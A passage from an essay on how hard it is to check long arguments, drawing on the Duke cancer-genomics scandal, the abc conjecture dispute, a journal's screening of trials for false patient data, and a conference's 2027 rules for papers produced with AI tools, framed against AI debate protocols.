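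Baggerly and Coombes call such work time-consuming but do not estimate the hours. Baggerly's *Forensic Bioinformatics* (2011) gives the dates. They sent their first question to Duke on 8 November 2006, and the Duke team acknowledged the shifted gene lists on 22 January 2007, almost eleven weeks later. The full account appeared in September 2009. Researchers on a separate project did estimate hours. They reconstructed a computational method from another laboratory's incomplete records and could ask former members of that laboratory for help. UC San Diego's *Research Team Quantifies ‘The Difficulties of Reproducibility’* reports their estimate that a novice would need 280 hours, or seven full working weeks.

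The Duke team also replaced its data several times, and according to Baggerly there was never a fixed version with a clear record of where the data came from. The team could therefore change its account after hearing an objection, which cross-examination prevents Alice from doing.

Finding the errors did not settle the dispute either. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* rejected one of the statisticians' letters twice without explanation. *Lancet Oncology* rejected another, calling it part of "a statistical debate with no right or wrong answer". In October 2009, after the full account appeared, Duke suspended its clinical trials and began an investigation. During the investigation, the Duke team posted new test data for 59 tumour samples. Baggerly and Coombes found that 43 had the wrong sample labels and the other 16 had the wrong gene labels, and they reported this to Duke. The investigation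 nevertheless concluded in January 2010 that its results strengthened confidence in the approach, and the trials resumed.

The trials stopped for good only after *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. Duke suspended them again within days. The claim could be checked without statistics, and Duke acted on it faster than it had on almost four years of work reconstructing the analyses. *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology* (Baggerly, 2025) reports that the trials had enrolled 117 patients and that the US Office of Research Integrity officially found fraud in November 2015.

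### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide any of the three is usually larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, far below 128. The conjecture states that for any exponent greater than 1, c is larger than the product of the primes raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

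In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Other number theorists struggled to follow the papers. Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote in December 2017 that his colleagues were very reluctant to say there was a problem "because they can't point to any definitive error." Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, said that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would vouch for the proof, even off the record.

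Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix conclude that there is no proof and that small changes will not rescue the strategy. They dispute the reasoning that leads to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, on which the claimed proof of abc depends. Mochizuki and Hoshi deny that there is a gap.

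Roughly, Mochizuki compares quantities that come from many versions of the same mathematical structure. The comparison yields new information only if the versions really differ. Similarly, measuring a table with two different rulers may reveal something about the rulers, but measuring it twice with the same ruler shows only that the table is as long as itself. Scholze and Stix hold that the versions are effectively the same. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi argues that Mochizuki never adequately proved that distinct versions exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to claim that they cannot.

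In 2020 a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute, with Mochizuki as its chief editor, accepted the papers. The mathematician Peter Woit wrote in *Latest on abc* that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts stood by a public statement that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed.

By 2026 both supporters and neutral mathematicians were turning to the proof checker Lean. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, outlines in Lean code the step that leads to Corollary 3.12, and treats formalisation as a way to communicate the theory as well as to verify it. The outline's details still have to be filled in, so it does not yet settle the dispute. A separate group, Project LANA, reported in July 2026 on its own attempt to check the theory. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of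 IUT Theory*, the group has not decided whether there is a gap or whether its members do not yet understand the theory deeply enough.

That uncertainty is why the dispute takes so long to judge. Anyone who wants to judge the disputed step has to learn the theory first, and a person who then finds the step unconvincing may only have failed to learn the theory properly. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* sides with Scholze and Stix, but its writer first spent a few years on the theory, visited Mochizuki several times and attended conferences. Few people can spend that long on one corollary, and everyone else is as unable to judge it as the lay judges were in the physics debates.

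### What a summary hides

Medical trials usually reach readers as summaries. A trial that takes 20 measurements from each of 100 patients produces 2,000 numbers, and the paper prints a few dozen averages and percentages. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened submissions for the journal, tested how much these summaries conceal. He examined all 526 trials the journal considered between February 2017 and March 2020, and obtained individual patient records for 153 of them. He noted which trials contained false data, and called a trial a "zombie" if the false data made the whole trial worthless.

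| What Carlisle could see | Trials | With false data | "Zombies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summary only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Suppose someone fabricates half of a trial's data by copying the rows for patients 1 to 50 and pasting them in as patients 51 to 100. The average age and blood pressure are the same as for the 50 real patients, so the printed table looks normal. But anyone who sorts the rows in the spreadsheet will see every patient twice.

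The journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for records, so false data may have been more common among the 153 trials. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If false data were only a quarter as common among the other 373 trials, about 41 of them would have contained some, but Carlisle found only six. Carlisle also made the judgements alone, and may have mistaken some honest errors for false data. He still judged many more trials to be flawed when he had the records.

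This supports the idea behind doubly-efficient debate. A flaw that nobody could find in Alice's conclusion, or in her summary of how she reached it, may be obvious in the full transcript. But patient records are a transcript only of the data analysis. They do not show whether the patients existed, and a careful forger could invent records that contain no repetition. The judge in a debate can repeat a disputed step, but nobody can now measure what a patient's blood pressure was on a day in 2018.

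The journal later made requests for records routine. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how, from June 2023 to February 2024, the journal's editors requested anonymised patient data and statistical code for every trial they sent for review.

### Who knows that something is wrong

These cases differ in who knew about the flaw, and this determines what would have helped.

| Who knows | Closest case | What can help |
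|---|---|---|
| The author knows the flaw and hides it | Invented patient data | Demanding the full records |
| Nobody knows that there is a flaw | Kempe's proof | More readers, or a check of every step |
| Critics know that the result is wrong but cannot say why | Doubts about the abc proof before 2018 | Longer study, if the flaw is feasible to find |

An author who hides a flaw knows where it is, so questions can catch them in a contradiction. They have to keep their story consistent with the records, and any refusal to hand these over is suspicious. The Duke papers only partly fit this description. They involved fraud, but most of the errors that Baggerly and Coombes describe are slips that are easy to make in a spreadsheet, and Baggerly concluded from the exchanges of May 2007 that the Duke team did not know how its own method worked.

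When nobody knows about a flaw, no debate begins. Bob, for example, would have agreed with Kempe. This can give people a false sense of security, and the remedy is to check results that nobody doubts.

A critic who knows that a result is wrong but cannot say why is in the same position as Bob facing an obfuscated argument. Baggerly and Coombes were briefly in this position. In March 2007 they found that randomly chosen cell lines predicted patients' responses as well as the published ones did, which was strong evidence against the method regardless of which errors the Duke team had made. But they had already located some of the errors and could find the others with more work.

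The abc dispute before 2018 comes closer, because capable mathematicians distrusted a long argument and could not name a false step. But they doubted Mochizuki's proof, not the conjecture itself, which Scholze described as open, so they had nothing like Bob's primality test. After a week of discussion, two of them also named a step they considered false.

None of the cases shows that critics can be certain a published result is false when no feasible amount of work would reveal the error. Such cases would be hard to recognise afterwards, though, because scientists who reject a result without finding its flaw usually move on to other work, and historians tend to write about errors that somebody eventually found.

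### Ignoring arguments that one cannot assess

Most people cannot check a long technical argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander defends ignoring such arguments, however persuasive they sound. He describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which propose a radically different history of the ancient world, then by a rebuttal, and then by the reply to that rebuttal. Since he could not tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, he decided to trust the professors.

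The reasoning applies Bayes' rule. Suppose 2% of radical theories are true, and a skilled advocate can make any of them, true or false, sound convincing to a layperson 90% of the time. A layperson who hears a convincing case should still give the theory a 2% chance of being true. If false theories sounded convincing only 30% of the time, that chance would rise to just under 6%, which is still too low to justify believing the theory.

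The policy prevents many mistakes. Out of 1,000 such theories, a person who believes every convincing case accepts 882 false ones and 18 true ones, while a person who ignores them all accepts no false ones but misses all 20 true ones. Alexander acknowledges this drawback and is glad that some people do take strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

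A judge in a debate who rejects every long argument makes the same trade. When people do this, they also need an authority to defer to, and that authority must have checked the argument. Outsiders who left the abc proof to number theorists were right to treat the conjecture as unproved. At *Lancet Oncology*, deferring to authority protected an error. One comment on Baggerly and Coombes's letter was that "you can't have much better publicity than Nature Medicine", and another cited the "withering criticism" that the Duke team had made of their work. Similarly, when Heawood, a little-known lecturer, contradicted Kempe, a celebrated Fellow of the Royal Society, someone who trusted reputation alone would have wrongly sided with Kempe.

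### Papers that their authors do not understand

In all these cases, critics could at least question an author who understood the work or claimed to. AI systems are weakening the assumption that such an author exists. Because of this, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result or answer questions about it.

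The rules took effect for papers due in November 2026:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and the conference makes all submissions public.
- Every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but have to disclose how.

The limit of five addresses the number of papers. The two previous meetings received about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the 99 committee members have to write or organise about 50 each, compared with 24 before. The call for papers also lets the committee reject an unclear paper without a full review, so that reviewers do not have to reconstruct its central ideas.

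The video tests the author's understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This saves a lot of work, since watching a talk takes half an hour and checking a proof can take weeks. But the conference may then turn away a correct proof because its author cannot explain it.

The talk is also weak evidence that a proof is correct. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and three of those without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. A speaker who explains the main ideas for half an hour would probably never mention the line with the wrong sign. Kempe understood his flawed proof well enough to publish two improved versions of it, and could no doubt have explained it well in a talk.
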